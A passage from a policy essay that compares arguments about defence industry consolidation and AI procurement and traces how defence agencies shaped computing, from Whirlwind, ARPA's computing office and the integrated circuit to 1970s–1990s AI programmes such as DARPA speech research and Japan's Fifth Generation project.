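Both camps centre their history on a 1993 dinner at the Pentagon, to which the defence secretary, Les Aspin, and his deputy, William Perry, invited some two dozen industry executives. Perry showed them a chart and explained that the defence budget could not support all their companies now that the Cold War was over. He encouraged them to merge and offered to repay some of their restructuring costs. Critics called the offer "payoffs for layoffs". Norman Augustine, who ran the aerospace company Martin Marietta, called the dinner the Last Supper. His company merged with Lockheed in 1995.

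Over the next two decades, mergers reduced the industry to five large contractors: Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. Sankar counts 51 large contractors before the dinner, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts more than 75 firms. Nobody in this debate likes the result. By the early years of the first Trump administration, nearly two-thirds of contracts for major weapons systems had only one major bidder, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Courage to Learn*.

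Sankar argues that the dinner did more harm by cutting defence off from commercial innovation, which he calls the "Great Schism", than by reducing the number of competitors. Before the Berlin Wall fell, he writes, only 6% of spending went to defence specialists, compared with 86% now. The rest went to companies that also sold to the public, such as Chrysler, which made cars and missiles, and the cereal company General Mills, which made guidance systems.

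Mullins thinks the dinner gets far too much blame. She cites a 1989 estimate that the number of companies supplying key defence sectors fell from about 118,000 in 1982 to 38,000 in 1987. Chrysler sold its defence division in 1982. By 1989, four firms held 97% or more of the business in fighter aircraft, nuclear submarines and several other fields. Foreign competition and corporate debt were weakening American manufacturers of all kinds. Two later studies support her on the mergers. One found they would probably have happened without the Pentagon's approval. The other found that defence mergers followed mergers in the wider economy more closely than they followed defence spending.

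Sankar's figures of 6% and 86% cover major weapons systems, not all defence spending. He also says that defence spending was "slashed by 67%" after the Cold War, which cannot be true of the whole budget. Mullins reports a fall of 17% under the first President Bush and a further real cut of almost 8% for fiscal 1994. Still, the change from mixed companies to specialists is large, and the fact that it began earlier doesn't make it harmless. Mullins explains the causes of the mergers better, but Sankar may be right that the Pentagon suffered when companies with other customers left.

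Greenwalt takes Sankar's side in the policy argument but dates the start of the decline thirty years earlier. In his account, American defence innovation flourished during the Second World War and the 1950s, until planners and auditors in the 1960s replaced competing experiments with step-by-step procedure. The dinner only completed a decline that had already begun. His examples of success are missiles, satellites, jet aircraft and nuclear submarines. ARPA opened its computing office just as the period he praises was ending, so either the new procedures did not reach that office or they did less harm to research than to weapons.

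Glickman goes back further, to the Second World War. She writes that one federal corporation built about 30% of the factory capacity that American mobilisation depended on, and that a central board told industries what to produce. It ordered whiskey distillers to turn 60% of their output over to industrial alcohol. Greenwalt and Glickman both admire the results of that period, and either can find support in it because it combined commercial manufacturers and tight deadlines with a great deal of planning.

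The most useful disagreement between the two camps is about the 1990s, because the government then tried much of what Sankar now recommends. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 told officials to prefer commercial products wherever practicable and reduced the paperwork for companies that sold them. A senior Pentagon official said the act gave the department 95% of what it needed. A 1996 law made it simpler to buy information technology. Thirty years later, both camps agree that the Pentagon still buys new technology slowly.

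Sankar blames officials for ignoring the law. He calls its preference for commercial products "the most violated law in the land", and Palantir had to sue the Army in 2016 to make it comply. Mullins points out that the Pentagon's acquisition workforce shrank by half between 1989 and 1999, just as Congress was asking it to judge a wider range of products. She accepts that the reforms may not have gone far enough, but thinks complicated reforms need skilled people to carry them out.

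The record of the Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon set up near Google's headquarters in 2015, supports both cases. Lauren Dailey, a procurement specialist there, found a short provision in a 500-page defence act that lets successful prototypes skip a second competition. The unit built its business on that provision, and Pentagon use of other transaction agreements grew from about 1,700 awards in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024. Looser rules made this possible, as Sankar would expect, but they had no effect until someone with the right knowledge read them.

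### How the two camps answer each other

Companies such as Palantir say they can take on fixed-price work because their investors will absorb the risk. In a later essay, *What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security*, Mullins (2026) doubts that this will last. Fixed prices suit products that somebody already knows how to make. When the Pentagon used them for uncertain projects in the 1960s, companies bid too low, costs overran, and the government ended up carrying the risk anyway. In 1988, after more overruns, Congress restricted fixed-price contracts above $10 million to low-risk work. Mullins expects investors to steer companies away from costly, uncertain research that only the military needs and towards products with a commercial market. If she is right, buying from the market would leave much the same research gap that a joint agenda is supposed to fill.

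She also doubts that new companies will keep the market competitive. Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, has acquired nine companies since 2017, and Palantir has acquired seven since 2013. Georgetown Law's *A Practical Policy Agenda for the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* explains that a government can be the only buyer and still be weak, because it may depend on very few suppliers or lack the technical data needed to give the work to someone else.

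A buyer also can't judge a product it can't examine. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether the Pentagon can get enough data about companies' proprietary systems to test and monitor their performance. They also cite a 2018 Army contract with Microsoft, worth up to $22 billion, for headsets that would show soldiers computer-generated information about their surroundings. Microsoft produced no effective prototype, and the Army has since given the contract to Anduril. One failed project is weak evidence about commercial buying in general, but it shows that a successful technology company can fail to develop an effective military product.

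Plumb and Horowitz face this difficulty too. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon has removed many of the barriers to adopting AI since they wrote, but it still has to build the workforce, policy and infrastructure to use it widely. It remains unclear whether the Pentagon can evaluate systems before deploying them.

The commercial side also has good arguments, and staffing is the obvious one. A government that struggles to hire people who can choose an AI model will struggle more to hire people who can build one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent* describes hiring procedures that can drive well-qualified candidates away before they start. Toh and Mullins would say that this is a reason to fix the hiring, and for data systems they are probably right. The staffing objection is much harder for Dees to meet, because training a leading model takes far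 more experts than checking a supplier's work.

On dependence, Sankar argues that ordinary contracts can guarantee continuity, and that the fear of a company switching off its software in wartime is "a tired excuse" for excluding commercial firms. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 offers evidence for both sides. When Anthropic would not drop its limits on the use of its models, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier, and quickly signed deals with other companies on terms that appear to give it more control. That is how a competitive market should work. But according to press reports that Toh and Mullins cite, the military could not switch as quickly, and was still struggling to remove Anthropic's models from important systems.

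Public ownership also carries risks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that competition is how people discover which ideas work, and that a government with shares in AI companies would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, adds that presidents of both parties have already stretched that law well beyond mobilising industry for war, using it to subsidise industries they favour. These objections are strong against Ackerman's argument, but they hardly apply to a government that wants its own data in a readable format.

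### What the three positions disagree about

A joint agenda, commercial buying and public capacity are compatible up to a point. The Pentagon could buy a language model, own the data the model works on, and pay for research on how to test it. But the three approaches compete for the same money and the same few experts, and the choice between them depends largely on five questions, the first four of which are factual.

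1. What made the Cold War contracts work? Sankar credits exceptional individuals and rivalry between the services. Greenwalt credits deadlines and flexible money, while Mullins and Glickman credit public investment and direction. If the sponsors chose the problems well, that helps the case for an agenda. If they mostly found talented people and left them alone, a government could fund research generously without one.

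2. What did the contracts return? The internet, GPS and semiconductors appear in nearly everyone's account, but a list of successes leaves out the failures and whatever the same money might have produced elsewhere.

3. What did they cost science? Defence money may have drawn researchers away from other problems or kept results secret. The advocates of buying and of public capacity say little about this, although a government laboratory can keep secrets as easily as a contractor can.

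4. Do governments still have the means? A joint agenda needs money that matters to the companies and officials who can judge their work. Public models need computers and engineers as well. Even commercial buying needs people who can tell a good product from a good demonstration.

5. Who should decide how the military uses AI? This is partly a question of values. Dees wants elected officials and military leaders to decide, Ackerman distrusts the companies' owners too much to leave them any say, and Anthropic has claimed the right to refuse some uses of its own models. But there is a factual side to it too, since a limit on use is worth having only if it holds once the military has come to rely on the system.

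## How far defence agencies directed the research behind modern computing

Cold War sponsors may have succeeded because they chose the right problems, which would support setting a research agenda. The case for an agenda would be weaker if they succeeded because they gave talented people freedom. Or companies may have innovated because they expected the government to buy the result. In that case, a government could skip most of the research contracts and offer a guaranteed purchase, committing in advance to buy a product that meets a stated standard.

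An air-defence computer, ARPA's computing office and the integrated circuit provide a rough test of how far defence agencies directed the research. All three are famous successes, so they may not be typical, but the records are good enough to show who stated the need, who chose the technology and who bought it in each case.

### Whirlwind and SAGE

In 1944 the US Navy wanted a flight simulator that could imitate any aircraft. It used simulators to train pilots and test new designs, but engineers had to build a special computer for each new aircraft. The Navy turned to MIT, where Jay Forrester, the engineer in charge of the computer, soon decided that analogue machines, the usual choice for simulators, would be too slow to respond to a pilot's controls in real time. He had learned about ENIAC, the electronic digital computer that the Army was paying for at the University of Pennsylvania, and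 in early 1946 he switched to a digital design. He also decided to make his computer, Whirlwind, a general-purpose machine that could do many jobs besides simulating aircraft.

The new goal cost far more. According to *The Organization of Federal Support*, a chapter of the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Forrester first planned a two-year programme costing $875,000. He estimated the cost of the computer alone at $1.9 million in March 1946 and almost $3 million in 1947. By 1949 Whirlwind was taking nearly 65% of the mathematics budget at the Office of Naval Research (ONR), and almost a tenth of ONR's total spending on research contracts. ONR's role in computing was to support scientists and mathematicians, and it began to doubt that a real-time machine would help them. It planned to cut the project's funding from $1.15 million a year to $250,000 in 1951.

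The Air Force saved Whirlwind because it needed a computer for a different military problem, air defence. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, George Valley, an MIT physicist who chaired an Air Force committee on air defence, looked for a way to track Soviet bombers. He realised that a real-time computer could combine reports from many radars, and he persuaded the Air Force to pay for Whirlwind. MIT then set up what became Lincoln Laboratory to develop the whole air-defence system, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE). The Air Force eventually spent $13.8 million on Whirlwind, and the Office of Naval Research spent about $3.6 million.

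Whirlwind's most valuable result was a new kind of memory. Forrester had planned to store data as electrical charges in special tubes, but the tubes were expensive and unreliable and held little data. He came across a new magnetic material, started work on a memory made of small magnetic cores, and later gave the project to a graduate student, Bill Papian. By 1953 core memory had replaced all of Whirlwind's storage tubes. Within five years it had replaced every other kind of computer memory, and it stayed dominant until 1973. No official had asked for it. Forrester's group went looking for a new memory because a real-time computer would not work without fast, reliable memory. The National Research Council's *Lessons From History* (1999), a later chapter of the same book, points out that core memory did not simply follow from advances in materials science.

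The engineers also had a good deal of freedom. Norman Taylor, one of SAGE's main designers, recalled that his group built a much larger 65,000-word memory without asking the steering committee. "We just had a pocket of money that was for advanced research," he said.

Purchasing came later and on a much bigger scale. MIT and IBM designed a production version of Whirlwind together, and the Air Force bought two for each of SAGE's 23 direction centres, so that one could run while the other stood by. Each centre took in data from more than 100 sources, mostly radars, and showed the results on screens where operators identified the aircraft. IBM built 56 computers for SAGE and earned over $500 million, nearly 30 times what the two services had spent on Whirlwind. At the peak, 7,000 to 8,000 IBM employees worked on the project. IBM then applied what it had learned to SABRE, the airline reservation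 system it sold from 1964.

Defence money also paid to train people. The Systems Development Corporation (SDC), a non-profit company that split off from the RAND Corporation to write SAGE's software, had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963. About 6,000 of them had left for other employers, and SDC had a policy of not raising salaries to keep them.

SAGE was a disappointment as a defence system. By the time the Air Force finished installing it in 1963, at a cost of $8 billion to $12 billion, the main threat was missiles rather than bombers. Working on the Air Force's problem still helped computing, mainly because the problem was hard. It required a machine that could keep up with events, run without stopping and show its results to people who were not programmers. Airlines and banks later wanted the same things.

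Of the three explanations, the choice of problem fits this case best, although no Pentagon planner foresaw the match between problem and machine. The Navy's simulator needed real-time computing, Forrester developed a general-purpose computer to meet that need, and Valley found a second use for it. IBM's orders explain how the technology spread into business, but they came too late to explain its invention. Whirlwind's near-cancellation also weakens the case for a single national agenda. ONR had sensible reasons to cut the project, which might have ended in 1951 if ONR had been its only sponsor.

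### Licklider's computing office

ARPA's computing programme had an unpromising start. In June 1961 the Pentagon gave the agency $5.8 million for research on command and control, which is how commanders find out what is happening and send orders. The agency also received a large computer that the Air Force had intended as a backup for SAGE and no longer needed, and it took on SDC because the company was short of work.

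Officials disagreed from the beginning about what the programme was for. Lukasik (2019), in *Unpublished Autobiographical Essay of Steve Lukasik on His Accomplishments at ARPA*, writes that Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, was thinking of the control of nuclear weapons. Jack Ruina, who ran ARPA, interpreted the assignment as a project on war games and how people work with machines. Lukasik, who directed ARPA in the early 1970s, says he learned only much later what Brown had wanted.

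A study commissioned by ARPA and published in November 1961 recommended research on programming, languages for communicating with computers, learning and pattern perception, and more reliable hardware. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Chigusa Ishikawa Kita, 2003) points out that the study never mentioned time-sharing, which became the programme's first large investment.

A time-sharing computer switches between users so quickly that each seems to have the machine to himself. J.C.R. Licklider, the psychologist whom Ruina hired in October 1962 to run the programme, had wanted such systems for years. As a consultant to Lincoln Laboratory, he had seen engineers work directly with a computer at a screen. In a 1960 paper he predicted that within 10 or 15 years "thinking centers", connected by a network, would combine a library with a computer that helped people to reason. A large computer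 cost too much for one person, so users would have to share it.

Licklider turned most of the programme into a new Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) and brought his own agenda to it. He looked for the best academic computing centres and tried to sign three or four large contracts and many small ones. Eight of the first nine organisations he funded, in 1963, were working on time-sharing, and four of the nine received money for AI. In *DARPA and the Internet Revolution*, the science writer Mitch Waldrop remarks that Licklider could have commissioned more conventional research from companies like IBM, which would have been happy to do it. IPTO's budget in 1965 was $15 million, much more than ONR or other agencies spent on computing research.

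Licklider sometimes told researchers how to do their work. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, had asked for money to build an interactive workstation around his own computer. Licklider told him instead to connect a display to SDC's surplus SAGE machine in Santa Monica and use the time-sharing system that SDC was about to install. Engelbart recalled that the first year was "very unproductive". Time-sharing was also not clearly the right choice. Wesley Clark, who designed one of the most advanced computers at Lincoln Laboratory, had argued in 1960 that it had a serious limitation. The shared systems of the time also could not support heavy use of graphical displays, although interactive graphics was closer than time-sharing to what a military command post needed.

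IPTO's largest early contract was Project MAC at MIT, which received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. Licklider justified it to the military as research on command and control, but he later told interviewers that he had wanted people to see computers as tools for communication as well as calculation. MIT already had a working time-sharing system, built with a National Science Foundation grant, and by 1964 the system connected 24 terminals across the campus. Project MAC set out to design a much bigger one, called Multics. IBM was unwilling to modify its machines, so MIT hired General Electric, with Bell Laboratories as a partner. Bell Labs withdrew in 1969, and two of its researchers, who thought Multics too complicated, wrote a simpler system called Unix.

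The first users of these systems were the researchers themselves. Businesses soon followed, but military commanders were not important customers. By 1967, 20 firms were competing to sell computer time over telephone lines, in a market worth $20 million.

ARPANET, the ancestor of the internet, came from Licklider's successors. Robert Taylor, who took over the office in 1966, wanted to connect the communities of researchers that had grown up around the time-sharing machines. He asked Lawrence Roberts of Lincoln Laboratory to run the project. Roberts refused at first because he preferred computer graphics, but he eventually gave in. ARPA asked companies for bids in the summer of 1968. At the small firm of Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), the request went to Severo Ornstein, an engineer who could not see what use such a network would be, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning,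 There Was Arpanet* (1997). BBN won the contract in January 1969.

*A History of the ARPANET* (1981), which Bolt Beranek and Newman wrote for ARPA, lists two objectives for the network: learning how to connect computers, and making computer research more productive by letting laboratories share programs and machines. Neither was to survive a nuclear war, though many people believe ARPA built the network for that purpose. The military argument for the network was that it would reduce waste. The Pentagon had hundreds of computer centres, and each had to recreate software that others already had and retrain staff who came from a centre with a different make of machine.

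The nuclear story has some basis, though. Lukasik writes that in about 1967 he looked up the original assignment on command and control. He saw that a network which passed messages in small packets between switching computers could keep nuclear command working after an attack on the country's leaders. Paul Baran had studied distributed networks of this kind at RAND in the early 1960s. A senior official could therefore support ARPANET for a different reason from the people who designed it.

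Historians disagree about how closely DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) directed the research it funded. In *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation*, Norberg (1997) summarises the standard history, which he wrote with Judy O'Neill. He says the office chose specific programmes with specific objectives, to remove bottlenecks in command and control, rather than supporting computing in general, and that ARPANET was designed inside the office. The National Research Council emphasises a "light touch" and quotes Ivan Sutherland, who ran the office between Licklider and Taylor, as saying that good research comes from researchers and not from outside.

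These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the freedom that mattered most belonged to the programme managers. They were mostly academics who came to Washington for about two years, and they could start a new project with approval from only the head of the office and the head of ARPA. Contractors who shared a manager's vision also had plenty of freedom, but those who didn't could end up like Engelbart. For ARPANET, the office set the goal, chose a firm to build the switching computers and gave several universities particular jobs. It left an informal group of researchers to work out the rules by which the universities' own computers would communicate, and they slowly reached agreement.

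IPTO is therefore good evidence for research agendas written by scientists, but poor evidence for agendas that military officers derive from their needs. Freedom explains much of what IPTO achieved, if that includes the programme manager's freedom as well as the researchers'. The promise of a purchase had almost nothing to do with it, because no one had offered to buy a thinking center.

This freedom also led to criticism and tighter control. By early 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had lost confidence in ARPA because he thought it was producing nothing, and his deputy favoured closing it. Lukasik complains that the computer scientists had turned a military task into computer science while "feathering their own nests". He and the director before him introduced procedures for choosing and ending projects. Lukasik also says he took ARPANET away from its creators, who would have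 liked to "research it forever", and in 1975 the Defense Communications Agency took over the network. IPTO's early independence had depended partly on being too small to attract attention. Ruina spent most of his time on missile defence, which had a far larger budget. An AI programme big enough to interest today's leading companies would attract more attention than IPTO did.

### The integrated circuit

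The armed services had an urgent problem with unreliable electronics after the Second World War, and this time they stated it clearly. The B-58 bomber contained 12 times as many active electronic components as the wartime B-17. Every component and soldered connection could fail, and the most complex equipment sometimes ran for only minutes between failures. Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a report from about 1965, describes how each service backed its own solution.

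The Army paid for the *micro-module*, a small standard package of parts that machines could assemble. It was more reliable than ordinary transistor circuits, but it still contained separate parts and connections. The Navy favoured *thin films*, which engineers deposited on an inactive base to form some of the parts before adding the transistors separately. The Air Force was more ambitious and wanted something at least ten times more reliable than existing components. Its idea, which it called *molecular electronics*, was a single piece of solid material that would do the job of a whole circuit. In 1958 it found a willing partner in Westinghouse.

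Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first integrated circuit the same year, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor devised a version that was easier to mass-produce. An integrated circuit, or chip, puts several transistors and other parts into one piece of semiconductor. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, by the economist David Mowery (2011), finds that the military paid for little of Kilby's research. But Texas Instruments wanted a product it could sell to the military, and Mowery thinks the prospect of large contracts worked much like a prize. Noyce gave a similar account at the time in *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, writing that some new technology had come from direct military subsidy and much more from company-funded research.

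In the foreword to the 1965 report, however, the Air Force's General Bernard Schriever attributed the chip's success to wise policy at the Pentagon, "dynamic management" by his own command and a "spirited response" from industry. The report describes the chip as the first useful product of molecular electronics. This is generous to the Air Force, because Kilby's chip still had recognisable transistors and resistors, and he developed it from his company's experience of making transistors. Texas Instruments did nothing to correct this impression. It built a small demonstration computer out of chips and advertised it to military contractors as a "Molecular Electronic Computer".

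The Air Force deserves some credit. It saw earlier than most that smaller parts and better soldering would not be enough, and it paid for development of the silicon chip after Kilby had invented it. It was right about the problem and roughly right about what a solution would look like, but wrong about which company would find one and how.

Government purchases then sustained the new industry in its first years. In 1962 Texas Instruments won a contract to design 22 special circuits for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile. The other big customer was the Apollo programme. The Computer History Museum's *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* reports that Eldon Hall, who led the hardware design of the spacecraft's guidance computer at MIT, persuaded NASA to use Fairchild's chips, a decision critics called reckless. By 1963 Hall's laboratory had ordered and used about 60% of the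 chips available worldwide, according to NASA. Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest customer by 1965, according to the Computer History Museum. That year the missile's guidance contractor bought $16 million worth of chips, according to Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965). This was at least a fifth of the industry's sales.

The website History of Computer Communications reproduces figures for the whole American market, and subtracting the government's purchases from the total gives the sales to everyone else:

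| Year | Sold to the federal government ($ million) | Sold to everyone else ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The government bought almost 80% of the chips that companies shipped in the first four years. Its purchases kept growing, but sales to other buyers nearly tripled between 1966 and 1968, from $70 million to $197 million.

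Early government purchases helped bring the price of semiconductors down to a level that commercial customers would pay. Mowery cites an estimate that production costs for early semiconductors fell by 20% to 30% each time the total number ever made doubled. At 25%, a circuit that cost $100 to make would cost $75 after one doubling and about $42 after three. Missile and spacecraft programmes were willing to pay high prices for light, reliable circuits, and their orders supported manufacturers through the early doublings, when costs were highest.

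Mowery also reports that in 1959 new semiconductor firms, including Texas Instruments and Fairchild, received only 22% of federal research and development contracts but made 63% of the industry's sales. The research money went mainly to established electronics companies, while purchasing contracts often went to newcomers. The figures cover all semiconductors, and the newcomers may have used discoveries made by the established companies. Still, the figures suggest that officials were better at recognising good components than at predicting who would invent them.

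Evidence from Europe supports the same conclusion. Mowery quotes a study by the economist Franco Malerba, who found that European governments spent less on semiconductors than the United States and put a larger share of the money into research, much of it in government and university laboratories. Most of those projects had no connection with a commercial product.

The chip is therefore the strongest case for government purchasing and the weakest for letting officials choose a technical path. It is weaker support for guaranteeing purchases in advance, because nobody had promised to buy Kilby's circuit in 1958 and the Minuteman contract came four years later. Texas Instruments took a risk on a customer whose needs and budget it knew well. One of the two decisive customers was a civilian agency, so the buyer did not have to be the military, but it did have to need the chip badly enough to pay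 for an expensive early version.

Mowery (2012) observes in *Defense-related R&D as a model for “Grand Challenges” technology policies* that the armed services often buy the systems that come out of the research they fund. This gives defence ministries an advantage over most research sponsors, because they have a reason to care whether the result works.

### What companies might have done without defence money

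The obvious way to judge what defence money added is to compare defence-funded research with research that companies paid for themselves. The usual examples of company-funded research, Bell Laboratories and IBM, were less independent of government than they first appear.

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 for commercial reasons. AT&T wanted to replace the huge numbers of amplifiers and relays that its growing long-distance network would need, and its head of research had started a programme in solid-state physics in the 1930s. But the inventors also drew on wartime radar research. The Army was supporting a rival group at Purdue University, and an Army scientist told William Shockley of Bell Labs that the Purdue physicists were probably only six months behind. The transistor would almost certainly have been invented without the Pentagon,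 and probably without Bell Labs too.

Military money then sped up production. By 1953 the Pentagon was paying for trial production lines at five companies, including AT&T. During the 1950s it also funded about a quarter of Bell Labs' transistor research, according to National Research Council figures drawn partly from the economist Kenneth Flamm. The rest of the money came from something like a tax, because AT&T was a regulated monopoly that recovered its research costs from telephone customers. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case with the government and began to license its semiconductor patents to any company for very little. New firms benefited from that settlement as well as from military orders.

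Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s, and still paid for about 35% in 1963. IBM built the 701, its first large electronic computer for sale, partly because it had assurances that two nuclear weapons laboratories would each buy at least one. Before 1960 the government supplied roughly three-quarters of the money in American computing, so almost no American computer company of the period offers evidence of what the market would have done on its own.

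The government's role is easier to see from the 1960s, when IBM could pay for most of its own research but left several of its scientists' excellent ideas unused. Ted Codd, an IBM researcher, worked out the relational database, which stores information in linked tables, but IBM saw it as a threat to the database products it already sold. John Cocke, also at IBM, invented a simpler and faster kind of processor, and IBM held it back for a similar reason. The National Science Foundation and the armed services funded university research on relational databases, and DARPA funded university research on the new processors. This research helped to show that both ideas worked, and IBM eventually sold products based on each of them. AT&T did research on packet networks but took no part in building ARPANET.

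Advocates of a public research agenda worry that companies neglect research that is slow or unprofitable. These cases suggest that companies also neglect research that competes with their own products. The databases and processors were neither slow nor unprofitable, but they competed with what the company already sold. An agency looking for neglected problems in AI might do well to ask which ideas would compete with the largest firms' current products.

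Many advances also came without military direction. Xerox and Apple did most of the work on the personal computer, although Xerox's laboratory had hired many researchers who began on ARPA contracts. The microprocessor, which puts the central part of a computer on one chip, came out of the market for electronic calculators, and the armed services had no direct role. Most computer manufacturers had announced time-sharing systems by 1965. Donald Davies, at a British government laboratory, thought of packet networks independently of Baran, and airlines already had their own networks.

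Packet networks of some kind would therefore probably have appeared anyway, but it is harder to say whether they would have looked like the internet. Most networks of the 1960s connected similar computers for a single purpose, such as booking seats. ARPA wanted to connect whatever machines its researchers had and let people use them for anything, and it is difficult to think of a company at the time that would have gained from paying for that. Without defence money, general-purpose networks and real-time computing would probably have been delayed more than the transistor or the chip, but no one can reliably estimate by how many years.

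Mowery thinks federal influence was strongest when these industries were young and the government was their main customer. Civilian buyers now dominate all of them, and technology often moves from commercial products into weapons instead of the other way round. He believes the Pentagon had lost much of its power to steer computing well before the current AI boom.

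## What happened when governments set agendas for AI, 1971 to 2007

ARPA's computing office paid for much of American AI research in the 1960s and asked for few specific results. Project MAC at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with hardly any stated objectives, according to another chapter of the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). From 1971, governments in the United States, Japan and Britain tried something closer to the joint agendas people propose today. They named things they wanted computers to do, set deadlines, and paid universities and companies to meet them.

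Most of these programmes missed their main targets, which makes them easy to cite against planned research, but some of those that missed still produced useful results.

### Speech Understanding Research

Lawrence Roberts, who had led the ARPANET project, took over the computing office in 1969. Two years later he started the Speech Understanding Research programme, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Roberts recalled that its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, thought no one could make a computer understand speech.

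Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Licklider and the AI pioneer Allen Newell, recommended a more modest goal of building a computer within five years that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A limited number of people would speak to it in a quiet room, on a restricted subject, and it should get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. Roberts committed $3 million a year and planned to follow the first five years with another five. The main contracts went to Carnegie Mellon University, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, SDC and BBN.

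In 1976 Carnegie Mellon's system, Harpy, came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. Nobody could be certain, because DARPA and the researchers had not worked out the details of the tests at the start. Some of DARPA's managers thought the programme had failed, and the agency cancelled the second five years. Licklider later said that the project "met its main objectives, but that wasn't enough to save it". He thought DARPA had wanted an impressive device to show people.

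The most valuable work came from two graduate students, James and Janet Baker, who had moved to Carnegie Mellon because it had a speech contract. Most other researchers were trying to give computers knowledge of grammar and of what a speaker might want to say, but the Bakers used probabilities. After "a cup of", for example, "tea" is much more likely than "key", so the computer should choose "tea" when the sound is somewhere between the two. Their method relied on hidden Markov models, which work out the most likely sequence of unseen causes (here, words) from a sequence of observations (here, sounds). The models came from government-sponsored research on cryptography in the 1960s, according to Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*. DARPA therefore funded the most successful approach, although it had not selected that approach itself.

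It took 26 years for something like Roberts's original ambition to reach customers. At IBM, the Bakers' next program needed about an hour to decode one sentence. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982, won the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986, and in 1997 released a program that took ordinary dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

DARPA resumed speech research in 1984 and first decided how to test the systems. Each year, DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards gave every team the same tasks and compared the results. Laboratories in Britain and France took part alongside DARPA's contractors. Everyone could see which techniques worked, and good ones spread quickly into products. The National Research Council adds that the contests may have narrowed the range of ideas that people tried.

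The first programme's goals look reasonable, since Harpy more or less met them, although one critic blamed DARPA for imposing short-term goals on an immature field. The damage came from the vague tests and from DARPA's expectation of a product after five years of research.

### The demand for relevance

While the speech programme was getting started, Congress was losing patience with open-ended military research. In November 1969, during the Vietnam War, it passed the Mansfield Amendment, which allowed the Pentagon to support basic research only if the research had "direct and apparent" use for a specific military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but the demand for military relevance lasted.

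DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell after the amendment, according to the National Research Council, although people often say that the amendment cut off money for AI. It did move several of the Pentagon's basic computing programmes to the National Science Foundation. The universities also lost some of their freedom, because Roberts and his successors had to justify the work by its immediate military value and asked for interim reports and tangible results.

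British AI researchers suffered more. In 1973 the mathematician Sir James Lighthill, who had no expertise in AI, surveyed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He thought its few successes belonged to older disciplines, and he was harshest about robots. His most serious technical objection was the *combinatorial explosion*. A program that has ten choices at every step must consider 100,000 sequences to plan five steps ahead, and ten billion to plan ten, so a method that works on a small problem can fail on a real one. After his report, British public funding for AI shrank to a few universities.

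Historians and participants disagree about Lighthill's influence in America. The historian James Fleck thought the Lighthill report and a similar Pentagon review pushed DARPA away from robotics and towards research with a defined mission. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later ran DARPA's computing office, said the report "didn't affect this country". American researchers had already been under pressure to show relevance for four years, so the report probably gave sceptics at the Pentagon a better argument for something they already wanted. SRI, which had committed heavily to robotics, lost money when DARPA moved away from the field, but its work on planning and computer vision lasted.

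### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation project to develop a new kind of computer for AI. The ministry set up a central laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). Japanese computer companies lent it researchers, usually for about three years, and did much of the work as subcontractors. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

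ICOT bet on *logic programming*, in which the programmer states facts and rules, and the computer looks for answers that follow from them. In an ordinary program, the programmer instead writes out the steps the computer must take. Given the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, a logic program can work out that Ann is Carla's grandmother. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes this kind of inference as the central function of future computers.

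A real problem may involve thousands of rules and an enormous number of possible deductions. ICOT planned to build machines for logic programs that would divide the search through these deductions among many processors working at once. The institute would then use the machines for expert tasks such as legal reasoning.

The engineers built machines that worked. ICOT's theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, ran faster almost in proportion to the number of processors it used. This is hard to achieve because nobody knows in advance which branches of a search will be long. Uchida (1994) says in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* that the prover also settled some open problems in algebra.

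Few customers wanted ICOT's technology. A high-level committee that MITI set up to assess the results admired the science but thought companies would not be able to sell the technology within a few years. All the major software also ran only on ICOT's own machines, so the ministry paid for a further two-year project, mostly to rewrite the software for ordinary computers running Unix. ICOT's budget fell from ¥7.2 billion in fiscal 1991 to ¥1.3 billion in 1993.

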